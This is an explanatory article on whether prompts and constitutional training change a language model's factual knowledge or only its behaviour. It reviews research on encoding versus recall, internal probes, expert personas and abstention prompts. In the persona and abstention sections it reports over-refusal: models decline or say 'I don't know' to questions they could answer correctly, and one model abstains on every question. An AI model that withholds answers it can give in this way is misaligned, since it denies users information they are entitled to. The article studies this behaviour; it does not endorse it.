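# Whether prompting and constitutional training can change a language model's factual knowledge or only its behaviour

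## What do prompts and constitutional training do to a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Developers and users steer these models largely with written instructions. Some instructions go into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Others go into a constitution, a document that a developer uses to shape the model's training. Both clearly affect behaviour, such as how long the answers are, which requests the model refuses and which warnings it adds. It is much less clear whether they can affect a model's factual knowledge, such as who holds an office or what year a war ended. The answer depends partly on how models acquire facts.

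### Pretraining, weights and the knowledge cutoff

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, its weights. They start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer runs the model over a huge body of text from websites, books and computer code, and has it predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. An algorithm then nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would have received a little more. In symbols, pretraining looks for weights that make the sum of

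−log P(next token | preceding tokens, weights)

as small as possible over the whole text.

A model that gives a high probability to "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" makes a smaller error than one that gives a higher probability to "Sydney", even though that formula doesn't mention facts. Reducing this error over trillions of tokens stores a great many facts in the weights, along with grammar, style and a fair number of common mistakes. The facts aren't stored as a list in which someone could look up Australia. Once the developer stops training, the weights of that version of the model stay fixed while people use it.

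The training text also ends at some date, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls the model's knowledge cutoff. In an update on its safeguards for the 2026 elections, Anthropic explained that Claude learns from a fixed dataset, so it will not automatically know about recent events and needs web search to find them. The data contains little about the last months before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. That may be why Anthropic gives its models a "reliable" cutoff, which can fall well before their release.

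Suppose someone asks Claude Opus 5, with web search off, which party won the House of Representatives in the US midterm elections of November 2026. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page where Anthropic publishes the model's standing instructions, gives its reliable cutoff as the end of May 2026. The weights can therefore contain plenty about the House, the two parties and the campaign up to that spring, but nothing about the result. The model might guess from polls in its training data, say that it cannot know, or name the wrong winner with complete confidence. What could a written instruction do about this?

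### What a prompt changes

When a model answers a question, it does the same thing as in pretraining: it assigns probabilities to the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and goes on. The text it is reading at that moment is its context, which includes the prompt and the conversation so far. What comes out therefore depends on two things:

P(answer | context, weights).

A prompt changes the context and leaves the weights exactly as they were.

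Much of the context in a commercial chatbot comes from a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's first message. Anthropic says on its page of published system prompts that it uses them to provide up-to-date information, such as the current date, and to encourage certain behaviours, such as putting code in a particular format. It also says that these prompts apply to Claude's website and mobile apps, and that updates to them do not reach the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. A programmer who uses the API gets the same weights without these prompts.

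Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) shows that a prompt can supply facts a model never met in training. Haiku 4.5's identifier carries the date 1 October 2025, and its reliable cutoff is the end of January 2025. Its prompt of 9 November 2026 describes how Anthropic released two newer models in June 2026, suspended access to them three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted the controls. Haiku 4.5 cannot have met any of this in training, and Anthropic wrote in the prompt that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". The model can answer questions about the suspension when the notice is in its prompt, but not in a new conversation without the notice, because the information was never in its weights.

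### "Be accurate" and "the winner was X"

The Haiku notice contains a fact. Many instructions contain none, and the history of Claude's election prompts has examples of both.

France held a snap election in the summer of 2024. According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), the company's model at the time had training data only through April and could not give accurate information about the new timing. Anthropic responded by making the cutoff date clearer in the system prompt and in a banner on the site. These changes gave users a better idea of the limits of the model's information, but did not supply the model with the new election date.

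A few months later the same problem came up in the United States. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose cutoff fell at the end of October 2024, days before the presidential election, Anthropic wrote only a rule that the model can't know either way about later events and should tell the person so. In the prompts for the Claude 4 models, the company added a statement that Donald Trump had defeated Kamala Harris. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) contains, in the same passage, an instruction to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2025 that the model cannot check and, a few lines later, the statement that Trump won in 2024. For Opus 5, Anthropic went back to using only the rule. The prompt of 9 November 2026, issued six days after the midterms, has instructions for handling news past the cutoff but doesn't give the result.

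The two sorts of instruction look alike, since each is a sentence or two of English in the same block of text, but a thought experiment separates them. In one imagined world the Democrats win the House in November 2026, and in another the Republicans do. Opus 5 has the same weights in both worlds, because its training data ended months before the vote. Its context, including the words "be accurate", is also the same, so it must give the same probabilities in both. If it names the Democrats 70% of the time, it is right 70% of the time in the first world and at most 30% of the time in the second. However the developer words the instruction, the two chances of being right cannot add up to more than 100%. The most that "be accurate" can do here is move some probability from guessing to "I don't know", which is a real improvement in the model's candour but not in its knowledge.

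"The Democrats won the House" is different, because a truthful developer would write it only if they had won. The sentence contains the information that the weights lack, so the model only has to read it.

This argument works only when the result is missing from the weights. If a different candidate had won the 2016 election, the training text would have been different, and so would the weights. When a model is asked who won that election, an instruction to take care might therefore affect whether it gives the right name. The instruction might also do nothing, and an experiment would be needed to find out.

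### What further training changes

Pretraining produces a model that continues text but is not yet a reliable assistant, so developers train it further in stages called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, usually by the same next-token method as in pretraining. Datasets for this stage vary widely in size. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts Alpaca, a simple early dataset, at 52,000 prompts and roughly 10 million tokens, Tülu 3 at about 500 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, which is used to train models that reason at length, at around 10 billion. Even the largest of these is small compared with the trillions of tokens in a large pretraining run.

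In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers. A person, another model, or a program (such as one that checks arithmetic) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score can be a single number, so it need not contain the correct answer.

Both methods change the weights, and developers use them for much more than making a model polite. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report, improvements in AI capabilities increasingly centre on post-training.

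A constitution is a document of principles that a developer uses to create and grade a model's training data. OpenAI calls its own document a "model spec". Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, said in a March 2026 talk that such a document can also serve as instructions, much like a system prompt, but that its use in training matters more.

Constitutional training is any training whose examples, documents or rewards come from a constitution. Unlike a prompt, it changes the model's weights, so its effects remain when the model is no longer given the constitution. They apply in every conversation, including those with no system prompt.

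Claude's constitution contains information as well as values, so the definition of a constitution doesn't rule out that training on it changes what a model knows. When Anthropic published the current version in January 2026, it said the document gives Claude both advice and information about its situation, and that Claude uses it to generate several kinds of training data. *Claude's Constitution* lists knowledge, values and wisdom among the things Anthropic wants the model to have. It also makes factual claims, for instance that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of models it has deployed. The form of the training data matters too, because Anthropic has trained models on machine-written documents about the constitution that resemble generic pretraining text, the kind of text from which models first learn facts.

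Constitutional training could change a language model's factual knowledge because it changes the weights, where facts are stored, but it doesn't necessarily do so. For example, training a model to end its medical answers with a suggestion to see a doctor also changes the weights, but could leave every medical fact unchanged. Whether the model's knowledge changes depends on what the training data contain and what the model learns from them.

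A definition of "knowing" doesn't help much with prompts either. No prompt can change what a model knows if "knowing" means having a fact in the weights, but a single line about the midterms can if it means being able to give the right answer when asked. Both uses of the word are reasonable, and distinguishing them requires several kinds of tests.

### Six questions in one

Whether written instructions can change what a model knows is several questions in one. These may well have different answers, and each answer may differ between prompting and constitutional training.

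- Can instructions add a fact? Opus 5 has no midterm result in its weights. After a prompt or a round of training, can it state one, and for how long?
- Can they alter a fact? Models trained on text from 2025 have read many times that Trump won in 2024. An instruction might get such a model to say that Harris won, which is some way short of getting it to reason about the world as if she had.
- Can they draw out a fact that is already there? Opus 4.6 is an awkward case. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explained why its prompt stated that Trump is the current president. Without that line the model would deny it, because of its cutoff date together with something it had learned earlier: that Trump lost the 2020 election and falsely claimed to have won it. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff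 of January 2026. But Opus 4.6 had training data reaching four months past the inauguration, so the fact was probably in its weights already. The line may have added something or only brought it to the surface, and Willison describes no test that would tell which.
- Can they hide a fact? Claude's system prompts forbid it to give out information for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A refusal shows that the model is withholding an answer, or perhaps that it has none to withhold.
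- Can they remove a fact, so that neither a rephrased question nor a little retraining brings it back? To someone who asks only once, a removed fact and a hidden one look the same.
- Can they supply a missing skill? In the prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5, Anthropic stated that the model could count letters or words accurately only if it wrote a number tag after each one. A model that counts correctly once it has read this may have gained a skill from the prompt. Or it could count all along and needed telling to write the numbers down.

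## What does it mean for a model to know a fact?

A model that gets a fact wrong may still know it, just as a model that miscounts the letters in a word may be able to count them if told to number them. Suppose someone asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, and the model names the Stone Roses instead of Oasis. Its weights may contain nothing about that gig. Or they may contain the fact, but the question didn't elicit it. The model may also be following an earlier instruction from the user to play a music fan who gets everything wrong.

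### Four things that "knowing" can mean

A model encodes a fact when the fact is stored in its weights. Researchers can't look up a fact in the weights, so they often test for it by giving the model a familiar context, such as an article about Oasis that stops just before the name of a club, and checking whether the model fills in the right name.

A model recalls a fact when it produces it in answer to ordinary questions, asked in different ways and without that helpful run-up.

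A model asserts a fact when it presents the fact to the user as true. Recall and assertion usually occur together, but a system prompt, a role, a refusal or a habit of agreeing with the user can produce one without the other.

Belief is harder to define. A workable definition is that a model believes a claim to the extent that it uses the claim when reasoning about other things and sticks to it when challenged. This leaves open whether the model experiences believing. If a model obeys a prompt to say that Harris won in 2024 but then describes American trade policy in 2025 as Trump's, it has asserted that Harris won while relying on Trump having won. Measuring how deeply a model holds a belief requires special tests.

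A single wrong answer can't show whether the model failed to encode the fact, recall it or assert it. Chance also affects which answer the model gives. Even when the model always picks the most likely next token, its answer can mislead, because the correct answer may be among the improbable ones, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) points out. Telling the failures apart requires several questions about the same fact, each asked many times.

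### Empty shelves and lost keys

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research (2026) tested encoding and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the article's text up to the word "bassist" and had it continue. They also gave it much the same text followed by a direct question. To test recall, they removed the article and asked who the bassist was and, in reverse, which band Paterson had formed with the other three. They worded each question in two ways, one close to the article and one more like everyday speech, for a total of four recall questions. Multiple-choice versions of those four brought the total to ten questions per fact.

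Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking switched on and eight times with it off, about 4.5 million answers in all. Thinking here means text that a model writes out before its final answer. Another model marked each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or "other", which includes non-answers. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect).

Three correct responses, one incorrect, two partly correct and two non-answers give 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. From these grades the researchers defined two terms:

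- A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions, without thinking.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four recall questions.

In this sense, knowing a fact means recalling it. The researchers deliberately made recall the stricter test. One success with the article in view is enough to suggest that the fact is somewhere in the weights, but recall that works for only one form of the question is weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

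The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these figures fell to 11–12%. Most of the models' mistakes were therefore failures of recall, and very few were due to missing knowledge.

Small models showed the opposite pattern. The smallest model in Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, has a billion weights and had 85% encoding failures, compared with 23% for the 27-billion version. As the models grew, they stored more facts but couldn't recall many of the new ones.

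The models recalled encoded facts less often when the facts were obscure or the question reversed the article's order. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but without thinking it recalled only 63% of the obscure facts it had encoded, against 85% of the popular ones. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when it reversed that order. But when the models could pick from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones.

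By contrast, the researchers found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 statistical comparisons between article-like and everyday phrasings. Adding about a paragraph of related text did help, even though the text did not contain the answer. So a prompt can help a model recall a fact without supplying it, at least when the prompt is an excerpt from the article the fact came from.

### Why thinking helps

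Thinking can help a model recall a simple fact, such as a bassist's name, as well as work through a long calculation. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts it had not encoded. Thinking also made these models more consistently right over the eight attempts, which random variation in the answers would not do. Together, these results suggest that thinking mostly helps a model recall what it has stored.

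In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two ways that thinking helps a model recall facts, one of which is that it gives the model more text to compute over. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had it answer again. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler. Accuracy fell again when the filler was very long, and no length of filler matched real thinking.

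Some of the improvement from thinking comes from recalling related facts. A model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. The researchers then removed the answer from that list, put the remaining facts in the prompt and switched thinking off. The model again named Birendra. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

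The model writes these helpful facts itself, so they can be wrong. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts in the model's thinking were correct, against 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of that difference arises because hard questions produce more errors at every stage, but a smaller gap remained among attempts at the same question.

It is less certain whether a user can get the same benefit just by asking a model to think step by step. In Calderon and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1, which had no special training in thinking, improved modestly when prompted this way. The Gemma models became more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight tries but less likely to give it reliably. The benefit of thinking may therefore depend partly on training. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, also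 found that models trained to reason do not by default reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that further training can improve this reasoning.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports a counterexample. When GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were asked for old share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, raising the reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how often they gave the right answer. The study compared levels of effort, though, rather than thinking switched on and off. It may also matter that few related facts could lead a model to a closing price, whereas a king's nine predecessors could lead it to him.

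### Right answers that a model never gives

All these tests judge a model by what it writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether its internal workings contain more than that. Their measure, K, starts from a list of candidate answers to a question, some correct and some not, and a method for scoring each one. Then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

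K is 1 when every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. The same list of answers can have a different K under each scoring method, and the study relies on this.

The researchers used three external methods, which rely only on the probabilities the model gives to words. The first measures the probability that the model would write the answer, the second adjusts this for the answer's length, and the third shows the model the answer and measures the probability that it labels the answer correct. The internal method uses a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the values the model computes internally while processing the question and answer. They trained the probe on a separate set of questions to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

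One worked example asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. The list had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 had a 76% probability of writing "BMW" and about 1% of writing "Volvo". "Volvo" still ranked above three of the wrong answers, while "Volvo Buses" ranked above none, so K was 3/8. Adjusting for length gave 2/8, and asking the model to check each answer gave 5/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, for 8/8. K depends only on this order, so it doesn't reflect how low the probe's scores were: 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.080 for "Volvo", just ahead of "BMW Group" at 0.065.

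The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. Three models with seven to nine billion weights each wrote 1,000 answers to every question, and the researchers added the true answer if it wasn't among them. Internal K was higher than the best external K for every model and every type of question, by a relative average of 40% (0.70 against 0.50 would be a 40% gap). The average gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2.

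For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that the model had produced no other correct version of the answer and had assigned the true answer a probability below 1%.

These models answered without thinking, so they might still be able to produce the missing answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest that much of what looks like hidden knowledge may be ordinary recall failure, which the right context could fix. But some of this apparent knowledge may be an artefact of the probe.

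### Sorting one hundred questions

An invented example shows why the type of failure matters. Suppose a model is asked about 100 facts, and its memory resembles GPT-5's in Calderon and colleagues' results. Without thinking, it recalls 62 of the facts, fails to recall 33 that are in its weights, and lacks the other 5. Suppose also that a developer has told the model to avoid certain subjects, and it answers "I don't know" about 10 of the 62 facts it can recall. Someone marking the test sees 52 correct answers and 48 failures.

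| What went wrong | Failures | How to recognise it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 5 | The model fails even with the run-up from the source text | Supplying the fact, through the prompt, a search or training on text that contains it |
| Encoded but not recalled | 33 | It completes the source text but fails ordinary questions | Thinking, related facts as cues, or training that rewards correct recall |
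| Known but not said | 10 | It answers correctly once the instruction is gone | Changing the instruction, or the training if that is where the habit comes from |

Based on GPT-5's figures, thinking would recover 21 of the 33 facts and leave 12 unrecovered. It might also let the model infer one of the 5 missing facts.

The wrong remedy can waste effort or do harm. Training the model on new documents about all 48 facts would reteach 43 that were already in its weights. Ordering it never to say "I don't know" may bring back the 10 withheld answers, but it also encourages the model to make up answers about the 5 missing facts.

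The real benchmark would be poor at finding those 10. Non-answers don't count towards g(q), and if a model gives only non-answers to a pair of matching questions, the researchers drop the fact from their totals. The study separates encoding from recall but provides little information about assertion.

A model can also give wrong answers when its probabilities contain the information needed for right ones, even if nothing instructs it to withhold them. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a very small model on 1,200 logic problems, asking whether each conclusion followed. The model answered YES every time, though only half the conclusions were valid. But YES generally led NO by more when the conclusion was valid, and the size of this lead separated valid from invalid conclusions fairly well. Requiring a larger lead before counting an answer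 as YES raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect and largely preserved how the problems ranked by that lead. The prompt therefore changed the model's answers much more than its ability to distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. The study tested logic rather than stored facts, but a yes-or-no factual quiz could go wrong in the same way.

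### Do the definitions hold up?

The encoding rate of 95–98% is a finding about encyclopedic facts. Developers value Wikipedia as training text, and other websites repeat much of its content, so even its least visited pages are well covered compared with most of what people write down. Davidson and colleagues tested models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers because coverage decreases in that order. The models did best on share prices, and even for recent lottery draws they never became reliable at both producing the numbers and checking them. Models could have failed to encode most of the facts in a company's internal records or a town council's minutes.

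A model might also complete an article by guessing. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that can't be guessed from the preceding text. The smallest Gemma model completed only about 14% of them, which suggests that a weak model usually can't guess them from the text alone. A stronger model will guess better, and without access to its training data, nobody can rule out that it guessed.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, so they could check which facts the models had seen in training. On multiple-choice questions drawn from that data, the largest model scored 80–83%. On questions about events after its release, it scored about 44%, even though the researchers had first removed every question that any of the models could answer without seeing the answer options. The model could not have recalled those events, so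 success at multiple choice is weak evidence that a model has encoded a fact. This somewhat weakens the finding that models recognise the answers to reverse questions.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall also comes from the scoring rule. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four others. Suppose that all six questions were equally hard and that a model passed each one 90% of the time, independently. It would then "encode" 99% of the facts and "know" only 66%, even with no difference between storage and recall. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the true effect must be smaller. GPT-5's results give an idea of its size. The model failed to recall about 35% of its encoded facts under the four-question rule, but only 17% when it had to pass just the two direct questions. The gap is real, but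 its measured size depends on how strict the test for "knowing" is.

A probe can show that information is present inside a model without showing that the model uses it, a warning that Villuri and colleagues trace to Belinkov's (2021) review, *Probing Classifiers*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the information may be left over from an earlier step and have no further effect. Probes can also be fragile. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that probes separated simple true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but did worse when the statements contained typos, negations or unusual word order, or were in another language. The probes did worse even when the researchers trained new ones on the altered statements, and even for questions that the model answered correctly. Probes may also be unable to tell whether a model has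 learned a fact correctly or wrongly, because *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which the internal states in the two cases were indistinguishable.

The results for OLMo 2 suggest that probes detect some effect of training. In Ye and colleagues' tests with no worked examples in the prompt, probes scored 71–83% on material the models had seen and 51–64% on material they hadn't. For facts about things that appeared only once in the training text, the probe score reached 84%, while the models' own answers were right 54% of the time.

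A badly placed cut-off, like the one in the YES-or-NO experiment, can't explain the *Inside-Out* results, because K only compares rankings. The strongest objection is that the probe may have learned in part what a dataset answer looks like. It learned from correct answers that matched the dataset's spelling exactly, and the true answers that the researchers later added to the lists came from the same dataset. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write free answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness as well as probes did, or better. Running the same test on the *Inside-Out* questions would help settle how much of the 9% is knowledge. The king of Nepal example is less open to this objection, because the model wrote the right name itself, from a prompt that did not give the answer away.

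## Do instructions and personas in a prompt make answers more accurate?

The prompt that led a model to identify the tenth king of Nepal contained facts about the other kings. Most instructions that developers write don't include relevant facts. They give the model a role, such as a world-class physicist, or tell it to be careful or brief. If such an instruction makes factual answers more accurate, it must do so by helping the model use knowledge already in its weights.

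"Accuracy" can mean the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, or the share of its answers that are correct. A model that answers only 10 of 100 questions and gets 9 right scores 9% on the first measure and 90% on the second. An instruction can raise one of these figures and lower the other, so it helps to count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

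Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested in their developer guides giving the model a role in the prompt. The idea is that experts write more accurate text, so a model continuing an expert's text should be more accurate too.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024), an early large study, tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with models from four families. Adding a role did not improve performance over having none. Picking the best role for each question afterwards raised the score considerably, but the researchers' methods for picking it in advance often did no better than choosing at random. Luck would produce roughly this pattern, because if a model guesses blindly among four options and each role makes it guess afresh, ten roles give a 94% chance that at least one leads to the right answer.

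Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, ran a harder test on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, on which people with a doctorate in the field score about 65%, and 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. The twelve conditions were no persona, an expert in each of eight fields, a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. Each model answered every question 25 times per condition.

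On the science questions, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline for any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 16.4). With dozens of comparisons, one such result by chance is not very surprising. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from any expert persona, and there were nine significant losses. Five expert personas modestly improved the accuracy of the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the engineer persona raising it by 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8).

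The ignorant personas did more harm. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the science questions, and the toddler persona also lowered GPT-4o's. When given an expert persona from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in about 10.6 of 25 attempts per question, typically citing a lack of expertise. Its weights were the same as in the baseline, so the persona had made it withhold answers, many of which it could presumably have given.

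These models are not current, and the study compared its expert personas with a standard system prompt that already called the model "very intelligent". Still, two studies with different questions and models a generation apart found similar results.

### Better manners, lower scores

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, reported that expert personas made answers to factual questions less accurate. They tested six open models, most with seven or eight billion weights, and measured factual knowledge with MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In their main comparison, the score was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a bare label such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens.

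The same kind of prompt improved some other results. A long "safety monitor" persona raised the share of jailbreak attempts that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more refusals out of 79. On MT-Bench, where another model marks open-ended answers out of ten, personas of experts in the matching field raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding and 0.20 for the humanities. Each of those categories has only ten questions. In one of the paper's examples, a writing persona turned a bland request for feedback into an email with a subject line and a numbered list, and the mark rose from 7 to 9. In another, a model that had correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice got it wrong when given the persona of a rigorous mathematician.

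Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model follow instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but this is a guess. Some of their results suggest that the extra text more likely disturbed how the model chose between answer letters. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D, so the model could not reason first or refuse to answer. With a persona describing a helpful assistant, Llama 3.1's score on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from picking letters at random. The same persona lowered the score on miscellaneous subjects, such as nutrition, by only six points. It can't have made the model forget economics but not nutrition. Merely deleting Llama's default system prompt also lowered its overall score by 4.4 points.

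The smaller losses are harder to dismiss. Expert personas matched to the subject lowered Qwen 2.5's score by 2.7 points and Mistral's by 1.4. Only a test with written answers could show whether the models failed to recall the answer or recalled it and chose the wrong letter.

### "Say so if you don't know"

Instructions about caution have much larger effects. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions, many of them about obscure facts. One prompt asked for an answer. Another told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't, and then to give its best guess anyway. The guess shows what the model could have answered.

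The last two rows of the table come from a different comparison. With both prompts, the model had to state its confidence and was told it would score +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". Only the second prompt included five principles, under the heading "constitution" in the system prompt, such as "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence". These principles are about the closest thing in the research to "do not make things up". The shares are calculated from the study's coverage and error rates, and some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

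| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to admit not knowing | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain question | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to admit not knowing | 48% | 23% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain question | 31% | 66% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B, told to admit not knowing | 0% | 0% | 100% |
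| GPT-5 mini, scoring and confidence only | 40% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini, the same plus five principles | 36% | 20% | 44% |

The instruction to admit ignorance reduced GPT-5 mini's wrong answers by 46 percentage points and its correct answers by 22. Of the answers it still gave, 78% were right, up from 47%. For many uses, that is an improvement overall. But when its best guesses were also counted, GPT-5 mini got 48% of the questions right, close to the 45% it got when the prompt didn't mention not knowing. It had withheld about half of the correct answers it could give. Llama withheld nearly all its answers, including those to the roughly three in ten questions it had answered correctly under the plain prompt.

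The five principles had a similar but smaller effect. They cut wrong answers by 9 points and correct ones by 4, so most of the answers they removed were wrong. With guesses included, GPT-5 mini was right on 45% of the questions with or without the principles. GPT-4o mini, an older model, was right on 37% with them and 38% without. Telling the models to be truthful changed which answers they presented as fact, but hardly changed how many they could get right.

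On hard enough questions, the model also fails to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5 mini got only 13% of SimpleQA Verified questions right under the plain prompt. When instructed to admit not knowing, it abstained on 84% of questions, and 82% of its remaining answers were still wrong.

### How unsure is unsure?

"If you don't know" leaves open how sure the model should be. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose writing the scoring rule into the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect

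p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

To follow such a rule, a model must estimate its own reliability and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models with three to eight billion weights. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised that to 91%. But with the line added, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one point, when it should have risen. With the line and a 75% threshold, the models answered about 8% of the questions correctly and 1% wrongly. They got 47% right when the prompt told them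 never to abstain.

So these models responded to the mention of abstaining, but the stakes had almost no effect. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, though, all four scored worse than a model that abstains every time.

Prompt wording can make models abstain even on questions that aren't obscure. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and models chose the new option 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with random unrelated words had a similar effect, which suggests that the models were not reporting doubt.

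### "Be brief"

An instruction to answer briefly can make a model's answers less accurate, even though it doesn't mention accuracy. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions based partly on satire and misleading forum posts. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National wins an election. A good answer has to explain that the premise is false, which takes a sentence or two. System prompts such as "Answer the question briefly" significantly lowered resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%.

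Asking for brevity seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary questions. *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025) found that the instruction "Please write as concisely as possible" lowered correctness by 1.7 points on average. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a brevity prompt shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by only 15%, so it could hurt large models more if the omitted words help them answer correctly.

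Asking for short answers also makes a model abstain less. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the 75% rule, abstention fell from 20% to 9%, perhaps because a name is shorter than an explanation of why one can't give a name. A developer who asks for both caution and brevity may therefore get less caution than expected.

### Why lowering accuracy is easier

Ignoring lucky guesses, the number of questions a model answers correctly is

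N × e × r × s,

where N is the number of questions, e is the share of the facts that the weights encode, r is the share of those that the model recalls under a given prompt, and s is the share of recalled facts that it actually states. An instruction without facts in it cannot change e. It can change r and s, but neither can rise above 1, and both can fall to 0.

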